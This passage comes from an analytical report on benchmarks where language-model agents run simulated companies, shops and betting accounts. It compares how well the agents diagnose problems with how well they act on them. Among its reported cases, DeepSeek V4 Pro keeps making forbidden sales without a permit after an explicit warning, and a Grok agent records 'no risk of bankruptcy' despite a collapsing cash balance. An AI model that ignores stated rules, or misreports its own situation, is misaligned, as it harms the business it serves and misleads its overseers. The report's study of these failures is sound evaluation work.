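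Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model from the same family as Qwen3.5-397B, survived four of its five runs. In the run that Han and colleagues use for comparison, it made four calls in month 0 and concluded, much as the larger model did, that the risk was low. It still made its first funding request by month 3. Over months 1 to 27, it opened the documents 15 times, ran eight forecasts, closed the books five times and made four funding requests.

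The small model did not predict the cash shortage either. It responded to a shrinking loan portfolio by requesting money to make it grow. Only 24% of its requests succeeded, but it made enough of them to build a large reserve. An agent can therefore survive in EnterpriseArena by requesting money often, even if it is not good at predicting when it will need the money.

### Was the analysis no better than inaction?

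Han and colleagues conclude that heavy tool use without timely action is no better than doing nothing. EnterpriseArena's design nearly guarantees this, because analysis takes no simulated time, so an agent that only analyses has the same cash as one that passes every month. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made almost six times as many calls per month as GPT-5.4 but never requested funding. Its company lasted 38 months on average, compared with 43 for GPT-5.4.

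The phrase "analysis without action" arguably fits Llama-3.3-70B better than Qwen3.5-397B, the model it was applied to. Qwen3.5-397B often acted. It raised an average of $25.9 million per run, some of it early, and its companies lasted 69 months. The trace that the phrase was applied to comes from one of its failed runs, in which it made fewer calls per month than its average of 3.9.

The verdict is too harsh on Qwen3.5-397B if read as a comparison with GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5-397B survived one run in five and GPT-5.4 survived none, though a difference of one run could easily be chance. Qwen3.5-397B looks worse in the two traces alone, where it kept analysing and failed about two years earlier than GPT-5.4, which stopped looking. That gap could also be chance, because GPT-5.4's company nearly failed in month 34.

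No amount of analysis was clearly best across the eleven models. The two that made the most calls, at 4.6 and 4.8 a month, never survived, and neither did the two that made the fewest, at 0.6 and 0.8. Qwen3.5-9B was in between, but so were several models that did badly.

The March version of the paper gives an overall survival rate of 16%, but the eleven models in its results average about 19%. The average is 16% only if Gemini-3.1-Pro is left out. That model has a survival rate of 50%, which is impossible with five runs. Its average score and standard deviation fit two runs, one of which survived. With two runs for that model, nine of the 52 runs survived, or 17%. Most agents still fail, but Gemini-3.1-Pro's 50% is very weak evidence.

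### Larger tests

Han and colleagues later expanded the study to 23 models and four agent frameworks, which organise an agent's reasoning and tool use in different ways. Only 15.4% of the runs survived, and larger models still did not reliably do better than smaller ones. The March tests used a single framework, so the new result makes it less likely that one poor framework caused the failures.

The revised paper also now traces the failures through three stages: what the agent observes, when it acts, and how much capital it asks for. This fits the Qwen3.5-397B run better than the original label does. The agent asked for money late partly because it had not looked at the accounts, and advice about timing alone would not have fixed that.

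Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each model more times in *Procedural Graphs*, a separate study of whether agents do better with step-by-step guidance drawn from a map of useful procedures. They ran four models in EnterpriseArena 50 times each, with and without the guidance. They describe a simulator with three scheduled crises, in months 32, 59 and 112, and a limit of one pending funding request per agent. These details differ from the March description, so survival rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

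| Model | Analysis calls a month, without → with guidance | Survival | Average raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.13 → 0.36 | 44% → 58% | $152.1M → $130.4M |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.47 → 0.40 | 26% → 40% | $27.2M → $30.1M |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 → 3.18 | 6% → 34% | $21.8M → $38.2M |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.94 → 12.53 | 0% → 0% | $0 → $9.4M |

Without guidance, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most extreme case of heavy analysis in either study. It made almost 19 tool calls a month, often checking cash and market conditions repeatedly within a single turn. It did not start raising money early enough and received none in any of its 50 runs. Its companies lasted 34 months on average.

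Among the agents without guidance, the models that made more calls survived less often, but the results with guidance show that analysis is not always harmful. With guidance, Gemini 3.1 Pro made more than three times as many calls and survived far more often, because the guidance told it to run forecasts and market checks before deciding whether to raise money. The same kinds of calls were useful when they led up to a decision. Of the three survival gains, only Gemini's is clearly larger than chance would explain with 50 runs.

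Lu and colleagues conclude that survival depends on raising money early, not on the number of tool calls. This is very plausible given the delay of up to six months in the rules. The amounts raised are weaker evidence, since a company that lasts longer has more time to raise money. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also survived slightly more often with guidance, even though it raised less.

In another experiment, a model revised the guidance over ten rounds by comparing successful runs with failed ones. Agents using the final version survived 17 of 20 test runs, while agents without it survived none. The first revision added an instruction to check cash and forecast how long it would last before making a financing decision. The second added an instruction to reuse notes, after which the agent made about 3 calls a month instead of 17. A later revision removed passing from the recommended steps. The guidance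 did not change the model, so the original failures did not come from a fixed inability to do the task. It is less clear whether the agents became better at judging when to act or only learned that raising money early is nearly always right in this simulation.

An agent can also act late because it misjudges a correct figure, rather than because it keeps calling tools. In one run by Lu and colleagues, an agent using Grok 4.1 Fast saw in month 31 that cash had dropped by about $7.4 million to $14.2 million. At that rate the money would last less than two months, yet the agent wrote that there was no risk of bankruptcy and closed the books. It asked for $20 million the next month and had $683,000 left the month after.

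A second Grok agent, which kept a running summary of past events, identified the same danger. In month 29 it estimated that its cash would last four months and noted that this was below its six-month safety margin. The next month it decided to raise $15 million to $20 million but entered the amount as 18, whereas the first agent had entered 20,000,000. The simulator rejected the request anyway because an earlier one was still pending.

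## An inventory experiment that separates diagnosis from action

When an agent in EnterpriseArena runs out of cash, it is often hard to tell whether it misunderstood the company's position or understood it and did too little. Deb and Krishnan built STOCKTAKE, a stock-ordering simulation from July 2026, to measure diagnosis and action separately. Each week the agent writes down what it thinks is going wrong and then places an order. An evaluator can check the diagnosis against the truth and judge the order by its cost.

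### Twenty-six orders and six hidden problems

The agent buys one product for a European importer that ships it from Asia. The importer starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Once a week for 26 weeks, the agent orders between 0 and 100 units and chooses a supplier and a route. The Suez Canal route takes about three weeks, while the route around the Cape takes about four and costs more. The agent's goal is to minimize the total cost over the 26 weeks. Each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week and each lost sale costs $20, so running out is much more expensive than holding spare stock.

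Six things can go wrong: demand can shift, the supplier can become unreliable, freight rates can jump, the port can become congested, product quality can slip, and the canal can close. Each changes by chance from week to week, and the agent sees only the symptoms, most of which are noisy. For example, when the port is congested, the reported wait for a berth rises from about 1 day to about 16.

The agent has several remedies. It can fly in up to 20 units a week at $15 each, and they arrive the following week regardless of conditions at the port. It can also lock in the current freight rate for several weeks, pay $40 to inspect a delivery, or sign a contract with a more reliable supplier.

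However, besides the free weekly report and the canal briefing, the agent can get only a $25 audit of its supplier, so it has little opportunity to stall by gathering more information. STOCKTAKE therefore tests the step after analysis, in which the agent turns a diagnosis into an order, and can't show whether heavy tool use makes agents act late.

Deb and Krishnan ran Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 once each on 50 fixed scenarios. The hidden problems in a scenario follow the same course whatever the agent does, so all four models faced the same problems. Some scenarios contain short, isolated shocks, some contain disruptions that last many weeks, and the rest combine several problems.

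### The two rules behind the score

Deb and Krishnan compare a run's total cost with the cost of two fixed rules, because the total means little unless we know how hard the scenario was.

The rule that marks 0 on Deb and Krishnan's scale ignores every symptom. Each week it orders enough to bring the total stock on hand and on order to about 93 units, which covers four weeks of normal sales plus a margin of about 13 units for ordinary variation. It always uses the same supplier and the Suez route, and never uses air freight or any other remedy. They call this rule the floor, although an agent can do worse.

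The rule that defines 1 on the scale is a fair reference policy, which sees the same weekly reports as the agent. After every report, it updates its estimate of how likely each problem is. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, works out what each option on a short list of orders and remedies would cost in them, and picks the option with the lowest average cost. Its choices depend partly on chance, so Deb and Krishnan use its average cost over 20 runs.

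The skill score is the share of the gap between the two rules that the agent closes:

Skill = (cost of floor − cost of agent) / (cost of floor − cost of reference)

In one scenario the floor cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539:

(9101 − 8539) / (9101 − 6932) = 0.26

Reading the symptoms saved the reference policy $2,169, and the model saved about a quarter of that. A negative score means the agent would have done better by ignoring the symptoms. Of the 196 scored runs, 33 scored above 1, which can happen because the reference policy can be unlucky and considers only a few order sizes.

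The comparison can only tell us about action if the reference policy is fair, meaning that it uses only information available to the agent. Suppose a reference policy could look up the true state of the canal and changed its route in week 4, while the agent changed in week 6. The agent might have known about the closure and done nothing for two weeks, or its reports might not have shown the closure yet. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a privileged reference of this kind for a simulated supermarket, which leaves both explanations open. With a fair reference, we know the agent had the information, but it may still have misread it, so STOCKTAKE also needs the written diagnoses.

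### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

A small language model, GPT-5 mini, read each rationale and listed the problems that the agent described as current. Deb and Krishnan compared these lists with what actually happened in each scenario. The 50 scenarios contained 283 stress episodes, meaning unbroken runs of weeks in which one factor was in trouble. The detection lag is the number of weeks from the start of an episode until the agent first names the problem.

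| | Episodes detected | Average detection lag | Mean skill | Median skill | Cheaper than the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most problems, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed widely. The two models with the lowest skill were even slightly quicker to name a problem than the other two. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents fail mainly in how they act on their diagnoses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's typical run was a little better than the floor, but several very expensive runs pulled its average down.

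The conclusion is sound for the two better models but less certain for the other two, because the detection rate does not account for false alarms. An agent that named all six problems every week would detect every episode immediately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 may have been quick partly because they reported problems too readily, in which case some of their spending went on problems that did not exist.

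Naming a problem is also only part of a diagnosis. An agent that knows the port is congested still needs to know how long the congestion will last to decide how many units to order. Under a formal test from Li and colleagues, a set of facts is enough to blame the decision only if at least one action is correct in all the situations that fit those facts. The names of the current problems would fail that test, so some of the errors that follow a correct diagnosis in STOCKTAKE may be errors of prediction.

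### Stuck goods and surplus stock

Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to analysis without action in the scenario where it scored 0.26. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and from week 20 demand rose to about 30 units a week. The agent saw the congestion building in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order, planning to reassess a week later. The port then delayed the orders the agent did place. By week 22 the agent had been out of stock for two weeks. It noted that ships were waiting 15 days for a berth, but it counted the 104 units in transit as four to five weeks of cover and ordered nothing. It had no stock left at the end of every week from 21 to 24, and each of those weeks cost between $660 and $823.

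The agent's reasoning was clearly wrong, since goods stuck outside a port can't restock shelves. But by week 22, when the agent gave this reason for not placing another sea order, it was already too late for one to help. The order would have arrived in week 25 at the earliest, when the congestion cleared and the delayed orders landed together. Those orders totaled 104 units, more than enough for the two weeks that remained. Stock for weeks 22 to 24 had to come from earlier orders or by air.

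The agent also did what it had concluded it should do. Its mistake came between the diagnosis (the port is blocked) and the conclusion (we have enough stock). *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found errors at the same step when language models played poker. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to state its chance of winning, the odds offered by the pot, the rule for using them and its decision. In a related test, its action contradicted its stated decision only 0.7% of the time. But about a third of the errors that Wang could classify came from misapplying a rule the model had just stated correctly, and nearly all of these were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut such misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. A knowing-doing gap can therefore come from faulty reasoning, even when the agent carries out its decisions.

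DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake in the two-week canal closure described earlier. It correctly diagnosed the closure in week 4 and the reopening in week 6. But its new orders and the goods already in transit came to almost ten weeks of normal sales, and it had to pay to hold them all. Its weekly costs stayed between $610 and $814 through week 8, and its skill score for the run was −1.45.

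The four-week freight lock was probably the cheapest part of this response, since it had no fee and fixed the rate at only 1.02 times the normal level. Some of the cost came instead from customs delays at the port in weeks 6 and 7.

### Why an empty shelf is an ambiguous sign

Deb and Krishnan also calculate a knowing-doing rate, the share of correctly diagnosed stress weeks in which the agent still ran out of stock. The rate was between 34% and 43% for every model in scenarios with persistent disruptions, and between 7% and 24% in scenarios with isolated shocks. Other researchers have found a knowing-doing gap in bandit problems, where a model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

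The severity of the disruptions probably affects these figures, so they don't reliably measure how often an agent knew what was wrong and failed to act. The agents ran out of stock more often in the weeks they diagnosed correctly than in the stress weeks they missed. The rates were 34% and 19% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 24% and 12% for Grok 4.5. Diagnosis presumably did not cause the shortages. A severe disruption is easier to notice and harder to withstand, so the diagnosed weeks were probably worse to begin with.

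Sea freight also takes at least three weeks, so an empty shelf in week 10 may result from an order placed in week 7 or earlier, before the disruption began. The agent may have responded well in week 10 and still run out of stock.

The rate also makes over-response look like success, because it ignores the cost of holding stock. Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall rate, at 34%, although it beat the floor in 40 scenarios. Grok 4.5 had the lowest, at 24%, and beat the floor in only 21.

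For these reasons, Deb and Krishnan do not use the rate to rank models. A better measure would subtract how often the reference policy runs out of stock in the same weeks, since even a good policy can run out when a port is congested for two months.

### Protection that costs too much

Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the floor in nine of the scored scenarios. In each of them, it spent more on air freight than the gap between its cost and the floor's. About nine in ten of its air orders in those scenarios came during a real disruption, so it was mostly overspending on real problems rather than reacting to noise. Comparing air freight spending with the gap probably exaggerates the waste, because a unit flown in for $15 may prevent a lost sale that would cost $20. Cutting out the air freight would therefore not have saved the full amount spent on it.

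According to Deb and Krishnan, GPT-5.4 made the opposite error. In 87% of the scenarios with a freight spike, it never locked the freight rate, and in 63% of those with quality failures, it never ordered an inspection, although it named these problems in its rationales.

Some of this restraint looks sensible at STOCKTAKE's prices. When quality is at its worst, 6% of a delivery is defective, so a delivery of 20 units contains 1.2 bad units on average. An inspection recovers about 70% of them. Even if each recovered unit saves both a $15 rework charge and a $20 lost sale, the inspection is worth about $29, and it costs $40. An inspection is worth buying only for deliveries of more than about 27 units. A freight lock helps only if the agent buys it before the spike. Once rates have quadrupled, a lock just fixes them at the higher level, so an agent that notices the problem only then is right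 not to buy one.

The evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 over-responded is less direct. Both had high costs and relatively full shelves, and their traces are consistent with over-response, but Deb and Krishnan did not break down the two models' spending.

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) measured over-response more directly, and with newer models, in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. They simulated a chain of four companies (a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory), each run by a separate agent using the same model. On day 11, a warning gives a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the importer's port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%.

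Joo and colleagues used as a benchmark a simple ordering rule that receives the same warnings and adds extra stock at the importer equal to the expected shortage. When the update pointed towards a closure, the chain run by GPT-6.1 Terra ordered 0.89 times as much extra stock as the benchmark. The figure was 1.84 for GPT-6.2 Sol, 2.36 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3.34 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The warnings raised the average cost of all four chains. The increase was clear for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, whose chains cost more on all ten demand patterns tested. For the two GPT models, it could be due to chance. On average, no model's chain benefited from the warnings even when the port did close. The best version of the benchmark, which added only half the expected shortage, benefited slightly from the same warnings.

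Sonnet 5.5 had the largest loss, which the size of its orders does not explain. An order takes four days to arrive, so the importer could prepare for the closure only on days 11 and 12. Sonnet 5.5 placed 27% of its extra orders on those two days, compared with 38% to 51% for the other models, and it ordered more than usual while the port was closed. These agents had no analysis tools, and Joo and colleagues set their reasoning effort to low, so an agent can evidently miss the last useful moment to act even without lengthy analysis.

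Sonnet 5.5 also gave too little weight to goods already on order. Its retailer and factory agents ordered more when more stock was on its way. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found the same error in other simulated supply chains run by language models, and people are known to make it too. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite error in STOCKTAKE by counting goods stuck at the port as available, so that trace is probably not typical of how models mishandle stock in transit.

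### How reliable the scores are

Each model played each STOCKTAKE scenario only once, so some of the apparent differences in skill are due to luck. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much luck can matter. Three models each played the same 25-week supply-chain game 30 times, with identical customer demand. The standard deviation of the total cost was 26% to 52% of the average. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, and its worst run cost 8,644.

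If repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 5 had a standard deviation of 26% of its $8,539 result, or about $2,200, that would exceed the gap between a score of 0 and a score of 1 in that scenario. STOCKTAKE results probably vary less, because it uses one agent, whereas Long and colleagues used four whose errors compound, but a score from one scenario is still weak evidence.

Averages over many scenarios are more dependable. GPT-5.4 beat the floor twice as often as Grok 4.5, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 could easily be due to chance.

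The diagnoses depend on a language model's reading of free text. When Deb and Krishnan had a second model grade 100 of the rationales, the two graders produced identical lists only 43% of the time, although they agreed 89% of the time on which real problems the agent had named. An agent may also notice a problem without mentioning it, so the detection rates are more likely to understate than overstate what the agents noticed.

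The poker experiment shows that the method used to read a model's reasoning can greatly change the results. When Wang used a program that searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", two models appeared to contradict their own conclusions in 22% and 26% of decisions. The figures fell below 2% when the models had to mark their decision with a fixed label. GPT-5 mini interprets text far better than a phrase search does, but STOCKTAKE could avoid relying on its interpretation by having agents list the current problems in a fixed format.

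Unlike the agents, the reference policy knows the true probabilities that drive the simulation. For example, it knows that a congested port has an 85% chance of staying congested for another week, while the agent has only a general description of how the port behaves. A score below 1 may therefore reflect ignorance of the odds as well as poor decisions. But that ignorance does not explain a score below 0, because an agent could have roughly matched the floor with an ordinary reordering rule and no knowledge of the hidden problems. The negative scores are thus the study's strongest evidence that the models' responses did harm.

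### Letting a formula place the order

If models diagnose problems well but order badly, one remedy is to have the model make the forecast and a standard formula calculate the order. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,320 ordering problems in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. They scored each run by its profit as a share of the most the shop could have earned by meeting all demand with no leftover stock.

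When delivery times were fixed, the combination worked best. On problems based on real clothing sales, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.488 when it placed the orders itself and 0.537 when the formula turned its forecasts into orders. One reason is that the model hardly adjusted to costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a lost sale cost the same as holding a unit, and in 76% when a lost sale cost 19 times as much. An agent that adjusts so little to costs is likely to buy too much protection, such as extra stock, when that protection is expensive.

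The result reversed when delivery times were random and a quarter of the orders never arrived. The formula scored 0.218 with the model's forecasts, while the model scored 0.353 alone and 0.385 when it could see the formula's recommendation and override it. The formula subtracts goods in transit from the amount it orders and cannot detect lost shipments. It therefore relied on stock that would not arrive in time, much as Claude Sonnet 5 did at the congested port.

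## Results from other simulated businesses and betting markets

Researchers have also put agents in charge of shops, supermarkets and betting accounts for months of simulated time. In many of these runs, an agent identified a problem and did not act on it, but there is little sign that further analysis caused the delay. In the betting simulation, an agent that did almost nothing would have beaten every model's average result.

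In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), agents bet on a season of English football. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), they spend 30 days running a shop that trades between countries, and in *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), they run up to four online stores for a year. RetailBench, the supermarket simulation by Zhang and colleagues, lasts 180 days.

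### What an idle agent would earn

Acting late hurts an agent only if it loses something by waiting, and that loss varies enormously between these simulations. The table shows estimates, based on each simulation's rules, of how an idle agent would end up.

| | Starting money | Idle agent | Best model | Models that did worse than an idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KellyBench | £220 | At least £218.80 | £203 | 5 of 5 |
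| Business Arena | $80,000 | $74,000 | $188,488 | 6 of 15 |
| E-Commerce Bench | ¥100,000 | About ¥100,000 | ¥1,431,425 | 3 of 18 |
| RetailBench | 30,000 | Out of money by day 50 | 24,351 | 0 of 7 |

The models' results are averages over several runs, except in RetailBench, where Zhang and colleagues report only the best run of each model.

KellyBench requires at least one bet on each of its 120 matchdays, but a bet can be as small as a penny, so an agent can stake as little as £1.20 over the season. Business Arena charges $200 a day in overhead. E-Commerce Bench charges running costs only for open stores. RetailBench charges 600 a day in rent, which uses up the starting money in 50 days. Four of its seven models lasted only 58 to 73 days, so their ordering and pricing kept them in business at most about three weeks longer than doing nothing would have.

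### When not betting is right

KellyBench gives an agent three decades of match results, detailed player statistics and bookmakers' odds for the 2023–24 Premier League season. The agent writes programs to predict results, places its bets, and moves to the next matchday when it is ready. Grady and colleagues ran five models through the season five times each, and a season took 500 to 1,000 tool calls. GPT-5.4 lost the least, 7.9% on average, and Kimi K2.5 lost the most, 89.6% on average. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything.

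The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor with no special knowledge loses about 5p of every pound staked. To make money, an agent needs probabilities that are better than the bookmaker's by enough to cover the margin. The Kelly criterion, after which the benchmark is named, converts such an advantage into a stake:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here f is the share of its money that the agent should bet, p is the chance of winning, and r is the profit on each pound if the bet wins. When f is zero or negative, the agent should not bet.

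In one run of Claude Opus 4.6, the agent's program gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. A winning bet would have earned £7 of profit for each pound staked, so f, the share of the agent's money to bet under the Kelly formula, was 32%. The agent cautiously bet a quarter of that, £17, and lost it. The odds implied a 12.5% chance, at which f is zero. The agent had sized the bet correctly for its forecast, but the forecast was far too optimistic.

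All five models had this problem to some degree. Their probabilities for the bets they placed were on average less accurate than the bookmaker's, which Grady and colleagues consider the fundamental cause of the losses. In most cases, the models probably should not have bet at all.

In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent made about 160 tool calls before its first bet and found that its predictions were slightly worse than the bookmaker's (an error score of 0.974 against 0.971). It then bet a penny on 60% of the matchdays. The agent's analysis supported not betting, and it acted accordingly, though an evaluator who saw many calls and tiny stakes might call this stalling. Counting bets would make the agent look more active than it was, because a penny bet satisfies the rule but risks almost nothing.

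It is not clear that anyone could reliably beat this market. A person with two years' experience of football modelling spent a week on the task, made only 39 bets all season and earned 5.1%. By that person's own probability estimates, the same bets would lose money 38% of the time.

### Faults that agents found and left in place

Grady and colleagues use the term "knowledge-action gap" for runs in which an agent knew what to do but did not do it. Their clearest example is a run of GLM-5. The agent wrote three critiques of its own strategy, and in each it correctly blamed a fixed 25% chance of a draw and an exaggerated home advantage. It noted that it had predicted 40% home wins when only about 30% had occurred, but it never corrected the draw probability or the home advantage.

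However, the agent did respond to its losses by requiring a larger advantage before betting. It recovered from a 58% loss to finish 14% down, the best result of GLM-5's five runs. Being more selective about bets partly makes up for bad probability estimates, so the gap was narrower than it appears from the uncorrected numbers.

Several runs of Claude Opus 4.6 are also ambiguous. In these runs, the agent recognised that its program was overrating the promoted teams but followed it anyway. Grady and colleagues had told the agents to bet by fixed rules and never on intuition, with the loss of all their money as the penalty, because the models might remember the real results. An agent that overruled its program because a prediction looked wrong would have risked breaking that instruction. It could still fix the program, as the agent that lost £17 on Burnley did. After losing £28 in all on the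 first matchday, that agent found the fault and rebuilt its program to rely on the bookmaker's odds. Its balance fell to £135 and then recovered to £219.

Other gaps between analysis and action came from errors in using the tools, which telling an agent to be more decisive would not fix. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for the Kelly criterion but never used it because it kept formatting its tool calls wrongly. One malformed call bet 98% of its money on a single match. In 13 of the 25 runs, the agent failed at least once to use the betting tools correctly.

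Agents lost 11.1% on average in runs where they kept updating their strategy and 70.0% in runs where they never did. This suggests that acting on new information improves returns, but the comparison is confounded by model strength, because the runs that Grady and colleagues describe as fully adaptive came from the two strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 also made its largest profit, 21.5%, in a run where it changed nothing all season.

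### Idle money and missing permits

Waiting was much less attractive in Business Arena, where agents could make a lot of money. The agent starts with $80,000, buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in several countries. Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each. Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51% of the runs lost money.

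Experts wrote several fixed strategies, the best of which reached $436,195. That strategy, like STOCKTAKE's reference policy, used only information the agents could see, so a hard market does not explain the models' results. However, the experts may have understood the simulation better than any newcomer could, which makes their result a demanding standard.

Pan and colleagues found that several weaker models left much of their money idle. Qwen 3.7 Max put only 22% of its starting capital to work, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 199% by reinvesting what it earned. But idle money alone costs only the $6,000 of overhead, so it can't explain why the six weakest models lost between $24,000 and $59,000 on average. Most of those losses came from fines for selling without a permit:

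| | Capital put to work | Average loss | Fines | Overhead | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 40% | $24,300 | $18,400 | $6,000 | $100 gain |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27% | $27,500 | $22,400 | $6,000 | $900 gain |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 22% | $32,000 | $25,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 loss |
| MiniMax M3 | 61% | $36,900 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $7,900 loss |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | $39,200 | $39,700 | $6,000 | $6,500 gain |
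| MiniMax M2.5 | 31% | $59,100 | $51,800 | $6,000 | $1,300 loss |

The last column shows the loss excluding fines and overhead. Apart from those two costs, most of these models roughly broke even. Obeying the rules would have saved them less than the fines, since some of the illegal sales presumably made money. Idle capital mainly cost them potential profits.

Being busy analysing does not seem to be why the agents left money idle. MiniMax M2.5 made only 194 calls to the simulation per run, while the three leading models made between 4,200 and 5,300. Frequent checking did not distinguish good agents from bad ones either. Pan and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second, refreshed its market information at a rate of 87%, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first.

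Pan and colleagues list "insight-to-action alignment" among the abilities that Business Arena tests, meaning the ability to carry out a sound plan with the right suppliers, quantities, prices, permits and timing. It has no separate score, and the closest measures are profit margins, shipping and tariff costs, returns on advertising, and fines. Margins ranged from 12% to 52%, and average fines from nothing to $51,750. Each measure mixes understanding with execution, because an agent may set a bad price either because it doesn't know about a tariff or because it fails to use what it knows.

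In one run, MiniMax M2.5 recognised that costs differed by country but charged the same price for each product in every country, and 98 of its 142 orders sold below cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro received an explicit warning that it was trading without a permit. It wrote that it had to fix this, but it never checked the requirements or applied for a permit. The minimum fine rises from $500 for the first illegal sale to $2,500 from the fifth onward. The agent made 34 such sales and paid $80,000 in fines, as much as it had started with.

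This is a clear knowing-doing gap, and the delay had a measurable cost. If the agent had stopped those sales after the fifth fine, it would have paid $7,500 in fines. However, it carried on selling instead of continuing to investigate the permit problem, so it was not stalling.

GPT-5.5 recovered from a similar crisis. On day 19 of one run, it had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped the program that was running the shop, sold off the slow-moving goods, raised prices to cover its costs and paused its advertising. It never finished any of its ten runs with less than it started with.

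### Acting on too little evidence

In RetailBench, agents often placed orders or changed prices before gathering the information they needed, which is the opposite problem to stalling. Zhang and colleagues measured how often an agent had looked at every necessary kind of evidence, such as demand, stock and supplier conditions, before acting. GPT-5.5 had done so for 97% of its actions, and Grok-4.3 for none.

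Agents that gathered more evidence generally lasted longer. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gathered the most and were the only two to complete the 180 days. This does not prove that gathering evidence helped them last, since a stronger model may be better at both.

Agents that gathered evidence could still make bad decisions. GPT-5.5 finished with less than its starting budget, and its prices were on average 18% away from the estimated best price. Zhang and colleagues call this second failure surface-level decision making. Agents relied on easily visible information, such as a supplier's price, and neglected the quality of the goods, which they had to infer from returns and reviews. Across all models' runs, they chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best-quality one 22% of the time.

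The third failure was the lack of a consistent policy over time. In the reported runs, agents looked at or acted on one to eight products a day, although the better stores sold more than 30. They ignored 33% to 88% of the products that were selling fastest or running out. When a store runs out of a product and no order arrives, the agent may never have looked at that product, even though the final result looks like late action.

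Too little scrutiny also hurt agents in *YC-Bench*, where they run a simulated startup for a year. Failing to detect clients who were out to exploit the company accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

### When looking things up takes time

Analysis uses simulated time in E-Commerce Bench, unlike in EnterpriseArena, so it can directly delay action. A working day has 600 minutes. Checking the balance takes 10 minutes, and a market search takes 30.

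Fan and colleagues ran 18 models through the simulated year five times each. Of the agents' 2,180 catalogue and supplier searches, 746 were identical to an earlier one in the same run. But these repeats took up an average of only 83 of the 219,000 working minutes in each run. Some probably recovered results that the harness had deleted.

The share of calls used to check the state of the business did not predict success either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned the most, used 23% of its calls this way. Claude Fable 5, which came second, used 3%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came twelfth, used 37%.

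Agents sometimes failed to take a simple action in time. Sales revenue goes into a separate wallet, and the agent has to withdraw the money before using it to pay bills. A withdrawal takes ten minutes and is free. The bank account was overdrawn on 177 mornings across the 90 runs, and on 66 of those the wallet held enough to cover the shortfall. Ten overdrawn mornings in a row mean bankruptcy, which happened in ten runs.

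In one of these runs, Qwen3.5-Plus opened four stores on the first day of the year and filled them with goods it could not sell. By 1 April it had ¥18,900 in the bank and was paying ¥251 a day for storage. It kept all four stores open through April, and its bank balance fell to ¥15. It closed three of them in May, one day before the bankruptcy rule took effect, which was too late. This resembles analysis without action, but the balances don't show whether the agent spent April analysing or simply carried on.

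GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.5 in both E-Commerce Bench and Business Arena. In E-Commerce Bench, it earned about twice as much and never went bankrupt, while GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs. Both bankruptcies happened on day 17, before any revenue had arrived, so withdrawing money sooner could not have prevented them.

### How different failures produce the same loss

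An agent that loses about a quarter of its money over a KellyBench season may have bet 5% of its money every matchday with no advantage over the bookmaker. In that case, the bookmaker's margin alone would cost it about 26% on average.

Another agent may have made good forecasts but bet too much on them. An agent that wins 52% of 120 even-money bets earns about 10% if it stakes 4% of its balance each time, but loses about 25% if it stakes 12%, because larger losses take more wins to recover from.

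A third agent may have realised in October that its forecasts were worthless but continued to bet normally until December, when it cut its bets to pennies. Only this agent acted too late. A fourth may have forecast and bet well but been unlucky.

An evaluator can separate these cases better with the record of bets than with the balance. They can compare the agent's probabilities with the odds and the results, check each stake against the Kelly criterion, and look for when the agent first concluded that it had no advantage. Bad luck is harder to rule out from a single season.

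Even in the same market, one model's results can vary widely. In Business Arena, differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35% of the variation in final net worth. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged $40,804 with a standard deviation of $46,130, so a single run is weak evidence of how well it usually does.

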